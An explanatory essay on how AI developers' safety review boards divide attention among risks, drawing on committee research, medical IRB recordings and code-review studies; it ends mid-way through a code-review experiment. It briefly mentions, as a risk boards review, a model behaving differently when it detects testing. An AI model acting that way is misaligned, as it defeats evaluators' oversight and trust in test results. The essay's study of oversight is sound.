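# How safety review boards at AI developers divide their attention among risks

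## What the boards do, and why committees might favour easy items

A safety review board is a standing body inside a company that develops artificial intelligence. Its members judge the risks of an AI system and either advise on or decide whether the company trains it further, lets its own staff use it, or releases it to the public. Companies use various names for these boards, such as advisory group, council or committee. Some of the risks they review come with test scores, such as how often a model breaks into a practice computer network. Others are hard even to state precisely, such as whether a model behaves differently when it can tell that somebody is testing it.

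Reviewers have limited hours, so they must divide their scrutiny, meaning the time, expertise and evidence they devote to an issue. The scrutiny an issue gets can differ from what its importance warrants. Many people who sit on committees suspect that this mismatch is systematic, because members dwell on what they find easy and hurry past what they find hard. This idea is known as the law of triviality, and software developers call the habit bikeshedding. Whether it holds for safety review boards is an open question. It is hard to study because no minutes, agendas or time records from such a board have come to light. Outsiders have to work from the companies' risk policies, the documents they publish with new models, reports on incidents, and the press.

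### Who reviews risk at three developers

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has compared the leading developers' risk policies as they stood in late 2025. Three of the developers have review arrangements detailed enough to compare.

OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group with members from several parts of the company. The group receives threat models (accounts of how someone could use a system to cause harm, or how the system could cause harm itself), along with separate reports on what the model can do and on its safeguards. It then recommends what level of protection the model needs. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board of directors oversees that decision and can reverse it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, criticises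 this arrangement and recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the group.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set out its decision process in its May 2025 policy on catastrophic risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of the policy, use reports on capabilities and safeguards to decide whether risks and safeguards remain acceptable. The matter then goes to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. Anthropic has since issued a third version of the policy, which the institute criticises for retreating from earlier commitments to pause.

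Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, divides the work among several councils. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company draws up a response plan, which "appropriate" governance bodies review and approve. Its examples of these bodies are the AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council also periodically checks how the company is carrying out its policy. That wording comes from the second version of the policy, and a third followed in September 2025. Under the policy, these bodies approve plans rather than only advise on them, but by the summer of 2026 the Future of Life Institute could not establish which of them can stop a release without the executives' agreement.

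At OpenAI and Anthropic, the people who judge a model work largely from reports prepared by other staff, so someone has already decided how much space each risk gets. Outsiders can't tell from this how the members spend a meeting, so ideas about that have to come from looking at committees in general.

### The reactor, the shed and the coffee

The most famous explanation comes from a satire, C. Northcote Parkinson's *Parkinson's Law* (1957), which imagines a finance committee of eleven people considering a £10,000,000 atomic reactor. Four of them, including the chairman, do not know what a reactor is, and three more do not know what it is for. Of the remaining four, only two have any idea what one should cost. One would have preferred different contractors, but the chairman says it is rather late for that. The other distrusts the round figure and the large share set aside for contingencies,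 and vaguely remembers that someone sued one of the consultants last year. To raise these doubts, he would first have to explain what a reactor is to colleagues who will not admit that they need the explanation. He says he has no comment, and the committee approves the reactor in two and a half minutes.

Item Ten is a bicycle shed for the clerical staff, at £350. Everybody can picture one. The members argue about aluminium, asbestos and galvanised iron for forty-five minutes and may save £50. Item Eleven is coffee at the meetings of a welfare committee, at £21 a year. The members discuss it for an hour and a quarter, then ask for more information and put off the decision.

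Parkinson's story illustrates his law of triviality, that the time a committee spends on an item is in inverse proportion to the money at stake. The law is partly a joke. The earlier research he cites is by a Dr Guggenheim, who escaped in his underwear from the conference where he presented it. If the shed's forty-five minutes set the scale, strict inverse proportion would give the reactor about a tenth of a second and the coffee twelve and a half hours. Parkinson does not keep to the formula himself. He supposes that members lose interest again below some small sum, perhaps £15, so that £10 and £10,000,000 might get the same few minutes.

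Parkinson's joke describes a serious mechanism, in which an item's price matters mainly as a proxy for how many members can follow the discussion. He adds that after the committee approves the reactor, some members feel uneasy about having contributed too little, and they use the shed to show that they are paying attention. Poul-Henning Kamp, a Danish programmer, popularised the image among software developers in 1999, which gave rise to the word "bikeshedding".

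### Has anybody tested it?

Many people who run meetings believe the law from experience. ICMA, an association of local-government managers, describes governing boards that spend what feels like hours on office supplies and then pass a multimillion-dollar building project with almost no discussion. Such stories deserve some weight, but they are a biased sample, because people rarely tell stories about boards that discussed the building project properly.

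Direct tests are scarce. Jordan (1979), in *A Note on Committee Behaviour Patterns*, examined a year of meeting minutes from a local authority committee, covering 22 meetings, 315 agenda items and 2,445 minutes of discussion. If Parkinson's formula held, cheaper items should have taken longer, but Jordan found no correlation between the sum involved and the time spent. Items worth 7.8 million and 3,000 in the local currency each took about 25 minutes, while one worth 93,000 took two minutes and one worth 74,000 took 35. The study covers only one committee, and Jordan did not report a correlation coefficient or a full list of sums, so readers cannot check how weak the relationship was.

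Time per item did fall as the agenda got longer. Each item took about 26 minutes at meetings with up to five items, and four and a half minutes at the one meeting with more than thirty. A second committee of the same authority showed a weaker version of the pattern, at five minutes an item when the agenda had 30 items and three minutes when it had 55. This matters when interpreting the time a review board gives to a risk, because an item can lose most of its time to the rest of that day's agenda, even if nobody found it difficult.

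Jordan suspected that understanding, rather than money, decides how long members talk, but did not measure understanding. So the study counts against Parkinson's formula but does not test his mechanism. Later researchers who took the book seriously have tended to study other parts of it. *Parkinson's Law Quantified* (2008), for example, examines Parkinson's claim that a cabinet stops working efficiently once it has more than about twenty members.

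The closest laboratory evidence concerns people deciding alone. In *Learning to hesitate*, Descamps, Massoni and Page (2025) had participants choose between options of uncertain value, with the chance to gather more information first. Participants gathered too much when they needed only a little and too little when they needed a lot. Descamps and colleagues attribute this to random error in people's judgement of whether they have seen enough. To see how random error could produce this pattern, suppose a reviewer has a one-in-twenty chance, after every step of an inquiry, of wrongly concluding that the evidence suffices. The reviewer will complete both steps of a two-step question 95% of the time, but all the steps of a forty-step question only about 14% of the time. On a small question, the reviewer can stop only slightly too early but can carry on for much too long.

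This result means that hard questions could get too little scrutiny even when no committee is involved. It does not test the law of triviality, which concerns how groups divide their time among agenda items.

### Four explanations of uneven scrutiny

If a review board spends an hour on a model's hacking test score and five minutes on whether the model behaves differently when it is being observed, at least four things could explain the difference.

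Members may discuss what they understand, as Parkinson proposed. If so, discussion time should rise with the number of members who can follow an item, regardless of its importance. Adding one specialist to the board should change little, since Brickworth had some expertise and still kept quiet. Several specialists might change much more, because they could talk to one another without first explaining the basics.

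Members may instead be discussing what they all already know, which is not always what is easiest to understand. A highly technical subject may fill an hour because everybody has read the same briefing on it. If shared knowledge drives discussion, the contents of the circulated report should dominate, and facts that only one member knows should come up late or never, however simple they are.

Boards may instead give more attention to risks that can be measured, because members can compare a number with a threshold and argue about it. If so, a difficult technical subject with a good test should get close scrutiny, while an easily understood worry without one, such as lonely people coming to depend on a chatbot, should get little. A new test should also increase the attention its subject gets, even if nobody on the board understands that subject any better.

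Finally, the members may be following a rule or a form. If a company's policy lists the risks that its board must consider, the board will tend to work down the list. A sudden shift in attention on the day the list changes would be a sign of this. Such rules can also set how deep a review goes. The Future of Life Institute records that when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company's policy did not require a comprehensive capability assessment, because the model did not meet the policy's definition of "notably more capable". Anthropic still ran automated tests and compared the model with earlier ones.

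The last two explanations are hard to distinguish in practice, because people who write rules prefer to require things that others can measure. OpenAI's risk policy, for instance, sets formal thresholds in areas where mature tests exist. To tell the explanations apart, one would look for a form that requires an answer nobody can measure, or a good test for a risk that appears on no form.

A board that gives risks unequal time is not necessarily misallocating it. Perhaps reviewers ought to spend their time where it can change a decision, which may not be where the stakes are highest. If no evidence about a risk exists, an hour of discussion may produce nothing, and a board can sensibly spend that hour on a test result instead. But this is a weaker excuse for a board that could have asked someone to find the evidence and did not. It also does not excuse Parkinson's committee, since cutting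 the reactor's price by one per cent would have saved £100,000, two thousand times what the members hoped to save on the shed.

### What hidden-profile experiments found

Of the four explanations, the one about shared knowledge has experiments designed to test it. They use a task called a hidden profile, in which a group can identify the best choice only if its members share facts that each of them alone knows.

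Stasser and Titus (1985) explain the idea with a small example in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. Three people must choose between A and B. Seven facts favour A and four favour B, all equally convincing. All three people know the four facts that favour B and one of the facts that favour A. Each person also knows two facts in favour of A that the others don't. Each therefore knows three facts for A and four for B, and prefers B. If they told one another everything, they would find seven facts for A and four for B, and choose A.

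Stasser and Titus give two reasons why group members don't tell one another everything. People tend to recall and put forward facts that support what they already prefer, and a fact that many people know has more chances to come up. The second reason is a matter of probability and applies even if nobody is timid or foolish. If each member who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, independently of the others, then a fact known to one person comes up 30% of the time, while a fact known to all four members of a group comes up 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴).

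In the experiment, university students met in groups of four to choose the best of three invented candidates for student body president. Each candidate's full profile had 16 items. Candidate A had eight positive items, four neutral and four negative; B and C each had four positive, eight neutral and four negative. Independent raters had scored the items beforehand, so A was the best candidate by the students' own standards. In some groups, every member received the full profiles. In a second arrangement, used with 21 groups (84 students), each member saw only two of A's positive items but all four negative ones, and all four of B's positive items but only one negative one. Each group still had all the items between its members. A third arrangement also hid A's strengths, but divided the facts about B and C to split the members' first preferences between them.

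When the facts were divided among members, groups generally did not pool them. They chose the candidate whom most members, or at least the largest bloc, had favoured at the start, rather than A. Before and after the discussion, the experimenters also asked members what they remembered about the candidates. The answers indicated that discussion had tended to preserve members' distorted impressions instead of correcting them.

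Student elections are very different from a company's review board, but the pattern also appears among professionals working in their own field. Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1996), in *Diagnosing groups*, gave teams of three physicians two hypothetical cases to diagnose. All three physicians knew some of the facts about each case, and the rest were split between them. The teams were more likely to discuss the facts that all three knew, and brought them up earlier.

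Groups seem to make worse decisions because of the information they don't mention. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. As expected, the groups spent more of their discussion on facts that everybody had, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of the decision. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012), in a meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies from a 25-year period, also stress information coverage, which is roughly the share of the available information that a group discusses.

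One remedy is to tell the group which member is the expert on what, which Stewart and Stasser tested in 1995. In a separate experiment, a third of the groups had an expert whom the experimenters identified, a third had an expert whom nobody identified, and a third had no expert. Experts contributed more information than other members did, and identifying them strengthened this effect, but their presence did not lead anyone else to contribute more. So naming experts seems to get the named people to speak, and it would probably have helped Mr Brickworth. It helps less when a member's worry falls outside every assigned subject.

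Nobody has run this experiment on a safety review board, so the comparison is an argument by analogy. Stasser and Titus restrict their account to matters of judgement, where no agreed logic leads to a demonstrably correct answer. That covers whether a model's safeguards are good enough, but usually not whether the model passed a particular test. Unlike the groups of students, a board may meet many times, can ask for more material, and has members who know one another's specialities, all of which should help. But a written report sent to every member makes only its contents shared knowledge. Anything one engineer noticed but did not write down stays unshared, like Candidate A's missing strengths.

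### Why the clock is weak evidence

Timing a board's discussions is not enough to compare the attention it gives to different risks, because a short discussion may follow a great deal of work. Before Parkinson's reactor reached the committee, a sub-committee had reported, a professor had approved the general design, and a consulting engineer and a geophysicist had given their views on the timetable. The committee's two and a half minutes might be about right for a proposal that had already been reviewed this much. It is troubling, though, that Brickworth had questions about the cost and the consultants, and nothing suggests that the earlier work had answered them.

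A real parliament shows the same ambiguity. *Individuals, Institutions, and Innovation in the Debates of the French Revolution* (2017) uses statistics to measure how far each speech in the revolutionary assembly departed from earlier ones (its novelty) and how far later speakers took up what was new in it (its resonance). A group of committee speeches with high novelty and low resonance appears from late 1790. An individual speaker with such scores would have failed to move the debate. But the speeches suggest that the committees scored low on resonance because they had become so powerful that the assembly increasingly accepted their findings with minimal discussion. The statistics cannot show whether the committees deserved that deference.

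Long discussions are no easier to interpret. Jordan's committee spent longer on each item when it had few to discuss. In a laboratory study of groups of four and eight, experimenters varied how much of the information all members had in common. Groups that talked longer were no more likely to make accurate decisions.

To find out whether a review board misallocates its scrutiny, an investigator would need the agenda, the time spent on each item and the papers members received beforehand. The investigator would also need some record of what each member knew before the meeting, and an account of what specialists had already settled and which objections they had left open. This evidence would make it possible to begin to tell the four explanations apart, for example by checking whether attention moved when the board gained a new specialist, a new test or a new form. The investigator would also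 need an independent judgement of how much each risk mattered, to compare with the scrutiny it received.

According to *Information Sharing and Cognitive Centrality*, Stewart and Stasser also found that when groups write summaries of their discussions, they are more likely to include facts that were widely known beforehand than facts that one member brought. A board's minutes could therefore make its discussion look narrower than it was, so recordings or transcripts would be safer sources than minutes.

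Some relevant records probably exist. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the European Union's code of practice on AI, developers who sign the code must document their key decisions about risk and their reasons for choosing their safety practices, keep the documents for at least ten years, and show them to the EU's AI Office on request. This requirement gives the public no access, and even the documents the regulator sees may not show how boards divide their attention. A developer could justify every decision well without recording how long board members spent on each risk or what doubts a member chose not to voice.

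## Medical research ethics boards: what recorded meetings show

Medical research is one field where outsiders have recorded review board meetings. In the United States, hospitals and universities that run experiments on people rely on an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that examines each proposed study before it begins. Federal regulations let the board approve a study, require changes to it or refuse it, according to a checklist for reviewers from the MRCT Center (2023). An IRB therefore has more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which can only make recommendations.

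According to the National Academies, the regulations, known as the Common Rule, apply to research that federal agencies conduct, fund or oversee, and a study with only minimal risk may get a quicker review. The studies that come before a full meeting therefore tend to be riskier.

*How closely do institutional review boards follow the common rule?* (Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2012) tested boards against seven of the rule's criteria. These require researchers to minimize risks, ensure the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits, select participants fairly, obtain informed consent, monitor incoming data for signs of harm, protect participants' privacy, and take extra care with vulnerable people, such as children.

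Between November 2006 and July 2009, the team recorded and transcribed 20 meetings at 10 leading academic medical centres, covering 104 reviews. They also read each application, noted which relevant criteria it did not adequately address, and checked whether the board had raised them at the meeting. This design deals with one problem of judging boards by how long they discuss each topic, because it does not penalize a board for staying silent on a point that the application had already settled.

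### What the boards left out

The table gives the results. For the first six criteria, it counts only the reviews in which the application had left a gap.

| Criterion | Reviews counted | Reviews in which the board never raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Fair selection of participants | 52 | 31 (60%) |
| Comparing risks with benefits | 91 | 52 (57%) |
| Monitoring data for safety | 59 | 32 (54%) |
| Privacy and confidentiality | 52 | 13 (25%) |
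| Minimising risk | 82 | 17 (21%) |
| Protecting vulnerable people | 55 | 7 (13%) |
| Informed consent | 104 (all) | 2 (2%) |

Added up, the first six rows show that an average application had gaps on nearly four criteria. The board raised a little over two of them and missed about one and a half.

The 2% for consent is not strictly comparable with the other percentages, because the consent row includes every review, even those where the application had handled consent well. But consent came up in 102 of the 104 reviews, more than any other criterion would have even if boards had discussed the others in every review where the application had left no gap. In that case, protecting vulnerable people would have come up in 97 reviews, minimising risk in 87 and comparing risks with benefits in 52. In 92 reviews (88%), the board questioned something about consent or asked for a change.

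Boards do not always resolve the subjects they raise. Relias Media's *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions*, a trade-press interview with Lidz, reports that two of the 65 discussions of minimising risk ended without settling the matter. Lidz said that boards often failed to compare risks with benefits because they usually considered the risks but took it for granted that the research was worth doing. He conceded that whether a study will teach anybody anything is "a really hard question for an IRB to tackle successfully".

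He thought fair selection suffered for a different reason. Some applicants simply said they would exclude all vulnerable subjects. Because this looks cautious, a board may feel it has protected those people and never ask whether the study had a good reason to exclude them.

Later writers have not always repeated these numbers correctly. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* (Bloss, Nebeker and colleagues, 2016) reports that boards requested changes to the consent document in 88% of cases, but that figure also includes reviews in which the board only raised questions. The paper also reports that 50% of reviews did not compare risks with benefits. The original figure is 57%, or 52 of the 91 reviews where the comparison was missing from the application. The lower number probably comes from dividing 52 by all 104 reviews.

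Bloss and colleagues correctly report 21% for minimising risk, but describe it as a share of studies with more than minimal risk. According to Relias Media, it is a share of the 82 reviews in which the application lacked enough information about minimising risk. Boards raised the protection of vulnerable populations in 48 of the 55 reviews that needed it, their best result outside consent, yet Bloss and colleagues list it among the topics boards rarely discussed.

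### Counting reviews and counting talk

Earlier findings from the same project suggest that IRBs pay more attention to danger, and less to consent forms, than the table might imply. *An Observational Descriptive Study of IRB Decision Making* (Lidz, Candilis and colleagues, 2009), a poster of early results, reported that committees appeared to spend most of their attention on minimising risks and assuring the quality of the research. Revising the language of consent forms took less time than the team had expected. The poster gives no figures for this and does not state what the team had expected.

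Both findings can be true, because the 2012 paper counted the reviews in which a topic came up, while the poster described how boards used their time. If a board holds ten reviews of 20 minutes each, it might spend two minutes on consent in all ten and ten minutes on risk in eight of them. Consent would come up in 100% of the reviews but take 10% of the time, while risk would come up in 80% of the reviews and take 40% of the time.

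The word "consent" also covers more than wording. UMass Medical School's *Topic Codes for IRB Meetings*, the project's guide to labelling the transcripts, distinguishes between the process of obtaining consent, the content of the consent form, and the form's grammar and layout. It counts remarks about risks described in the form as remarks about content. For example, one reviewer wanted the form to tell participants what extra risk a procedure carried, or that it carried none. The guide files that remark under consent forms, though the reviewer was clearly thinking about danger. Lidz and colleagues may not have used these exact labels for the 2012 paper, but the example shows how a discussion of consent can be a discussion of risk.

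Risk also involves separate questions, including how to make a study safer and whether the study is worth the danger that remains. A board can spend half an hour on the first and never ask the second. The 2012 figures are consistent with this, since boards missed the first question in 21% of the reviews that needed it and the second in 57%.

People inside the system often have a harsher impression. In Relias Media's *Do IRB meetings follow the Common Rule?*, a board member reacts to the 2012 results by complaining that "we spend all of our time fussing about the wording of the consent form". Lidz suggests in the same article that boards may spend more time than necessary on the form's details, and doubts that an 18-page consent form protects anybody. A member quoted in *The Ethics Police?*, an interview study of IRBs, judges the board's power by how many consent forms it sends back. Such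 impressions may also come from counting reviews, since someone who sees questions about consent in nearly nine reviews out of ten could easily conclude that meetings cover little else.

The recordings give good evidence that boards raise consent more reliably than anything else, but only preliminary evidence about how they use their time. There is better evidence that boards skip some questions altogether, including some of the most important ones. The recordings don't show boards rushing through major issues and lingering over trivial ones.

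The sample probably makes IRBs look better than they generally are. About half of the boards the team approached declined to take part, and those that agreed knew they were being recorded. They also belonged to rich institutions, which, as Lidz remarks, ought to be able to review research well.

### Who speaks, and about what

Candilis, Lidz and colleagues (2012), in *The Silent Majority*, studied IRB meetings at eight large centres and found that the chair and the primary reviewer, the member assigned to present a study, contributed substantially while the others contributed little. A meeting may have fifteen people in the room, but federal regulations require only five members, so Candilis and colleagues suggest that smaller boards might do the work equally well.

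That conclusion is open to doubt. Ten people who stay silent through a meeting may have nothing to add, or they may know something nobody asked about. Hidden-profile experiments give some reason to fear the second. *The Silent Majority* shows who talked, but not how much the quiet members could have contributed. *Institutional Review Board Assessment*, an article on measuring the quality of boards, warns that a few members often dominate because of their authority, expertise or personality. It also acknowledges that a discussion may be short only because the study was straightforward.

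What board members focus on varies with their background. In a poster, Lidz and colleagues quote a physician who checks first that a study has some scientific basis and then that its safety measures are adequate. A lawyer on a board, who doesn't expect to understand the medicine, looks mainly at whether the consent form describes the study and its risks fairly. Another reviewer asks whether their mother would understand the form.

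*The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards* (Lidz, Simon and colleagues, 2012) looks more closely at community members, who have no other tie to the institution. It draws on recordings of 17 meetings that community members attended and interviews with 15 of these members. They seldom served as primary reviewers and were hesitant about the role. As secondary reviewers, they were less active than other secondary reviewers and concentrated more on confidentiality. When they had no assigned role in reviewing a study, they were much more active and spoke more about what the consent form disclosed.

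The lawyer sticks to the part of the file that a lawyer can follow, a habit Parkinson might recognise, but this is also a sensible way to divide the work. Most participants are not doctors, so a reader without medical training is a good judge of whether a form makes sense. This is a problem only if nobody else can follow the medicine. Relias Media quotes Lidz on a cardiologist who has to review a kidney study and probably can't judge its risks alone. One reviewer in the poster looks up drugs on the internet and relies on the board's oncologist for the rest.

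Deference can narrow the discussion further. A reviewer quoted in the same poster said their board tends to trust the science of studies from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, because good minds have already looked at them. Relying on earlier work in this way may be fair, as with the specialists' reports that preceded Parkinson's reactor, but it assumes that the funder asked the questions the board would have asked.

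Laura Stark, who also sat in on board meetings and recorded most of them, sorted members' arguments into three kinds. She reports in *The Curious Case of IRB Voting*, published by PRIM&R, an association for people who oversee research, that appeals to professional experience tend to persuade colleagues most. A lay member who senses that a study is dangerous must therefore find a way to explain the worry, and do so without the kind of authority that usually persuades colleagues.

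### Does difficulty explain the gaps?

Parkinson's explanation fits only part of the table. Anybody can read a consent form, while weighing a new drug's risks against the value of what researchers might learn from it is hard, and boards often failed to do it. But minimising risk also often takes medical knowledge, and boards raised risk minimisation in 79% of the reviews that needed it. A layperson can ask why a study leaves out children, yet boards mostly did not question unexplained exclusions.

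What board members have read might partly explain why consent always comes up. Administrators at WellSpan, an American health system, checked which files members had opened before meetings. *Do IRB Members Read Protocol Review Folders Before Meetings?* reports that members typically opened one or two of the five documents they received. If the consent form is usually one of these, it may be the only document that every member has read. However, WellSpan's board members may not be typical of those that Lidz and colleagues recorded.

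The idea that rules and forms determine what boards discuss explains less than one might expect, at least in its simple version. All seven criteria come from the same regulations, but boards raised one of them in 98% of reviews and another in only 40% of the reviews that needed it, so listing a criterion was clearly not enough to ensure that boards raised it. This matters for AI developers, whose policies also list the risks that reviewers must consider.

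Consent involves more detailed paperwork than the other criteria. According to *Implementation of Common Rule Changes to the Informed Consent Form*, many IRBs require researchers to use the institution's own template, which includes wording required by the state or the institution. A reviewer can compare a form with the template line by line and find something to correct, but can't use a template to decide whether a study is worth its risks. If this is why boards focus on consent, they favour questions with a ready standard of comparison, which is close to the idea that reviewers favour what they can measure. The recordings alone can't confirm this explanation, because the consent form is also the easiest document to read and the most widely shared, as well as the easiest to check.

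A board that spends time on research design may be doing what the Common Rule asks, rather than meddling in science, provided it looks at more than design. The rule, as reproduced in Michigan State University's *Revised Common Rule (2018 Requirements)*, tells boards to ensure that studies minimise risk by using procedures "consistent with sound research design". A badly designed study exposes people to danger without teaching anyone anything. Bloss and colleagues, however, describe changes to research design as something people typically consider outside an IRB's mission.

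### Moving consent and privacy to staff

Lidz suggested, among other changes, taking routine work out of the meeting. According to Relias Media, he thought a board could leave informed consent to its staff if it had a policy for this and the chair reviewed the results. Staff could also check privacy protections against a carefully designed list. The board would then have more time for safety and risk.

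Some boards already work partly in this way. Brigham Young University's *IRB Member Review Responsibilities and Guidance* keeps major problems with consent documents on the meeting's agenda. Reviewers record minor ones as comments in the software, and staff send them to the researcher by letter. This division seems sensible, since the board can still discuss consent without spending meeting time on grammar.

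Staff can also keep whole studies away from the committee. *Purview and Roles of Institutional Review Boards*, from the National Academies, describes a board for health and behavioural research where staff ruled more than 40% of submissions exempt from review in 2011 and 2012. Nearly 40% of new submissions went through the faster procedure in 2012. The full committee's workload fell, although the board had about 1,200 projects under way. Members may then have examined the remaining studies more closely, or they may have held shorter meetings.

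There is a case for moving privacy decisions in particular away from the boards, because members may know little about privacy. According to *Regulatory Changes in ANPRM*, a list of reforms that the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) was considering in 2011, IRBs were not set up to evaluate privacy risks and often lack the expertise to do so. The department considered replacing each board's judgement with uniform data security standards, which would be stricter where the data made people easier to identify.

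Moving both subjects to staff may leave community members, who bring a non-scientific view, with even less to say, unless the board helps them speak about other things. The proposal does not address this drawback. Community members focused more than other reviewers did on confidentiality when they were reviewing a study, and on consent disclosures when they were not. Staff would also need to notice when a complaint about a form is really about a danger. The poster describes staff work as highly organised and rule-bound, which suits checking a template better than spotting risks the template leaves out.

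### Checklists and outside specialists

Lidz also suggested that the chair keep a list of the Common Rule criteria and make sure that the board addresses and decides each one before moving on. This takes little effort and probably works for questions that boards forget, but a checklist doesn't guarantee a careful review. Relias Media reports that some boards in his study already had checklists on vulnerable populations and still never discussed why a study excluded such people. WellSpan also had a review checklist while its members were leaving most of their files unopened.

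A better list requires members to give reasons. The MRCT Center's document is about the fair selection of participants, the criterion that boards missed most often in the recordings. But even a good list makes the 2012 measure less useful, because if the chair reads out seven headings at every review, every criterion will come up in 100% of reviews, however little thought it gets. To find out whether the list had worked, someone would have to examine the reasons members gave and the changes they required.

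Lidz proposed that boards send studies on subjects their members don't understand to highly specialised outside reviewers, as academic journals do. That would help the cardiologist reviewing the kidney study. It would help less with weighing risks against benefits, because a kidney specialist can estimate a drug's dangers but has no special authority to judge whether the knowledge gained would justify them.

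Another approach is to prepare the quieter members. CARE-Q (2025), a programme at the University of California, San Diego, describes a panel of community reviewers who have one-on-one sessions with an IRB administrator, then review a practice study with a mentor before they take on a real one. This preparation addresses the hesitation community members expressed in the interviews. Boards could also check who is speaking. *Institutional Review Board Assessment* suggests using minutes, recordings or regular surveys of whether members feel heard.

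These proposals are all plausible, but no published study has recorded what boards discuss before and after adopting one. Government oversight does not provide this evidence either. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation that campaigns for reform, notes in a policy brief that regulators audit only a small percentage of the roughly 2,300 American IRBs each year, and argues that the government has failed to properly assess whether their reviews are rigorous.

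### One board for many sites

The largest change since the recordings has affected the efficiency of review more than what boards focus on. When a study ran at twenty hospitals, twenty boards might review it, and each could ask for different changes. The NIH adopted a policy in 2016 requiring a single IRB for the multi-site studies it funds, and the revised Common Rule now requires one in most cases. RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, reports that the Food and Drug Administration proposed changing its own rules to match in September 2022.

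In principle, one board could use the hours that twenty boards used to spend repeating the same work to do a single careful review, and it could recruit the right specialists. But if that board habitually fails to compare risks and benefits, the omission affects all twenty hospitals. Under the old system, one of the other nineteen boards might have caught it.

Some duplicate review also remains when a single board reviews a study for several sites. *A Blueprint for the Conduct of Large, Multisite Trials in Telemedicine* says that single review may speed up approval, but that institutions must choose a suitable board and agree to give up their own review. In *Ethical, regulatory, and practical barriers to COVID-19 research*, an IRB professional describes a case in which the single board had not documented everything the local site needed, and the local office did an extra review of consent.

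Researchers do not know whether single IRBs discuss risk better than local ones, partly because many single IRBs do not let outsiders observe their meetings. Between March 2015 and August 2017, researchers asked 49 single IRBs to take part in a study of how they deliberate. Only 20 took part in any way, and only ten of those allowed both interviews and observation of their meetings. Nine of the 11 academic boards took part, compared with seven of the 30 commercial ones, and the four largest commercial boards all refused. Several administrators at commercial boards were interested, but the companies' owners refused because they saw no financial or other business advantage in taking part.

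## Software code review: which defects reviewers find

In a recording of an ethics board, it is hard to separate what members find difficult to judge from who feels able to speak. Software code review comes closer to isolating what reviewers find difficult. When a programmer wants to change a program, colleagues read the new code, ask for corrections and eventually accept it. They normally do this through a website, each in their own time, and often there are only one or two reviewers. Code review is therefore a good test of how people attend to technical material, but weak evidence about committees. Researchers can also plant a bug and count how many reviewers find it, which would be much harder to arrange with a real ethics board.

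The word "bikeshed" also spread through software development, though through mailing lists rather than code reviews. In *Why Should I Care What Color the Bikeshed Is?*, Kamp (1999) wrote to fellow developers of the FreeBSD operating system under the subject line "A bike shed (any colour will do) on greener grass...". He was arguing from experience, and the studies of what reviewers find were done separately.

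### Three problems in four

Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified 388 defects found in nine industrial reviews and 371 found in 23 student reviews. About 75% were maintainability defects, which don't affect what the software visibly does but make the code harder to understand or change. Examples include misleading names and duplicated passages. Functional defects, by contrast, make the program behave wrongly.

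Mäntylä and Lassenius counted as a defect anything that the review team agreed was a departure from quality. Researchers who count only faults that make a program fail would find no maintainability defects, however long reviewers spent on them. But an earlier study by Siy and Votta, which Mäntylä and Lassenius cite, had a similar result. Of the findings from 130 inspection sessions, 60% concerned maintainability, 18% were functional and 22% were false alarms. Without the false alarms, maintainability makes up 77%.

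*Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects* (Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues, 2014) counted the changes programmers made during review rather than the comments reviewers wrote, which avoids giving reviewers credit for comments that nobody acted on. Of more than 30 projects examined that claimed to review code, only two reviewed every change. The study classified over 1,400 changes from those two, and the split between maintainability and functional problems was again about 75 to 25. Programmers discarded between 7% and 35% of review comments, and between 10% and 22% of the changes did not come from a written comment.

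For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird interviewed and surveyed developers and managers at Microsoft and classified hundreds of review comments. Finding defects was the main reason people gave for reviewing code, but the reviews were less about defects than they expected. Reviews also helped spread knowledge of the code within a team, a benefit that counting defects doesn't capture.

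The ratio among the problems that reviewers found does not show what they missed, so it does not establish that they were bikeshedding. The code may have contained three times as many maintainability problems, especially if the programmers had already run it and fixed the obvious failures.

Maintainability problems matter too. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment by Bandi and colleagues that compared two systems with the same functions but different internal structure. Adding a feature to the worse-structured system took 28% longer, and fixing errors took 36% longer. Even indentation, which can seem trivial, makes some difference. In another study they cite, people scored best on tests with code indented by two or four spaces, and worse with none or six. The value of fixing such problems depends on the software's future, since there is little point in making a program easier to modify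 if nobody will ever modify it again.

Some maintainability problems are also hard to fix. According to Beller and colleagues, structural problems require a deep understanding of the system. Changes to explanatory comments and to names, which made up about 20% and 10% of the changes in their study, seem closer to the easy subjects Parkinson described. So the 75% figure doesn't measure how much attention reviewers waste, or even how much they give to easy subjects.

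### The first file and the last

When researchers plant bugs in code, they can tell which ones reviewers missed. These experiments also show that scrutiny can vary for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Most review tools list changed files alphabetically, and in *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked whether a file's place in the list affects how well people review it.

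The researchers began with 219,476 pull requests (sets of proposed changes) from 138 popular Java projects on GitHub. Only 26,685 had any review comments from humans. Files nearer the top of a pull request drew more comments, even after the researchers controlled for the number of lines changed, the number of people commenting and whether the file was a test. The correlation was modest, at −0.20, or −0.15 when they looked only at the code as first submitted.

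Files early in the alphabet might get more comments because they need more, so the team ran an experiment in which 106 people, mostly software developers, reviewed the same five short files. One file had a "corner case" bug that denied customers at membership level 2 their 10% discount. Another was missing an instruction, which made the program double the shipping cost for British customers. Some participants saw the discount file first and the shipping file last, and the rest saw them the other way round.

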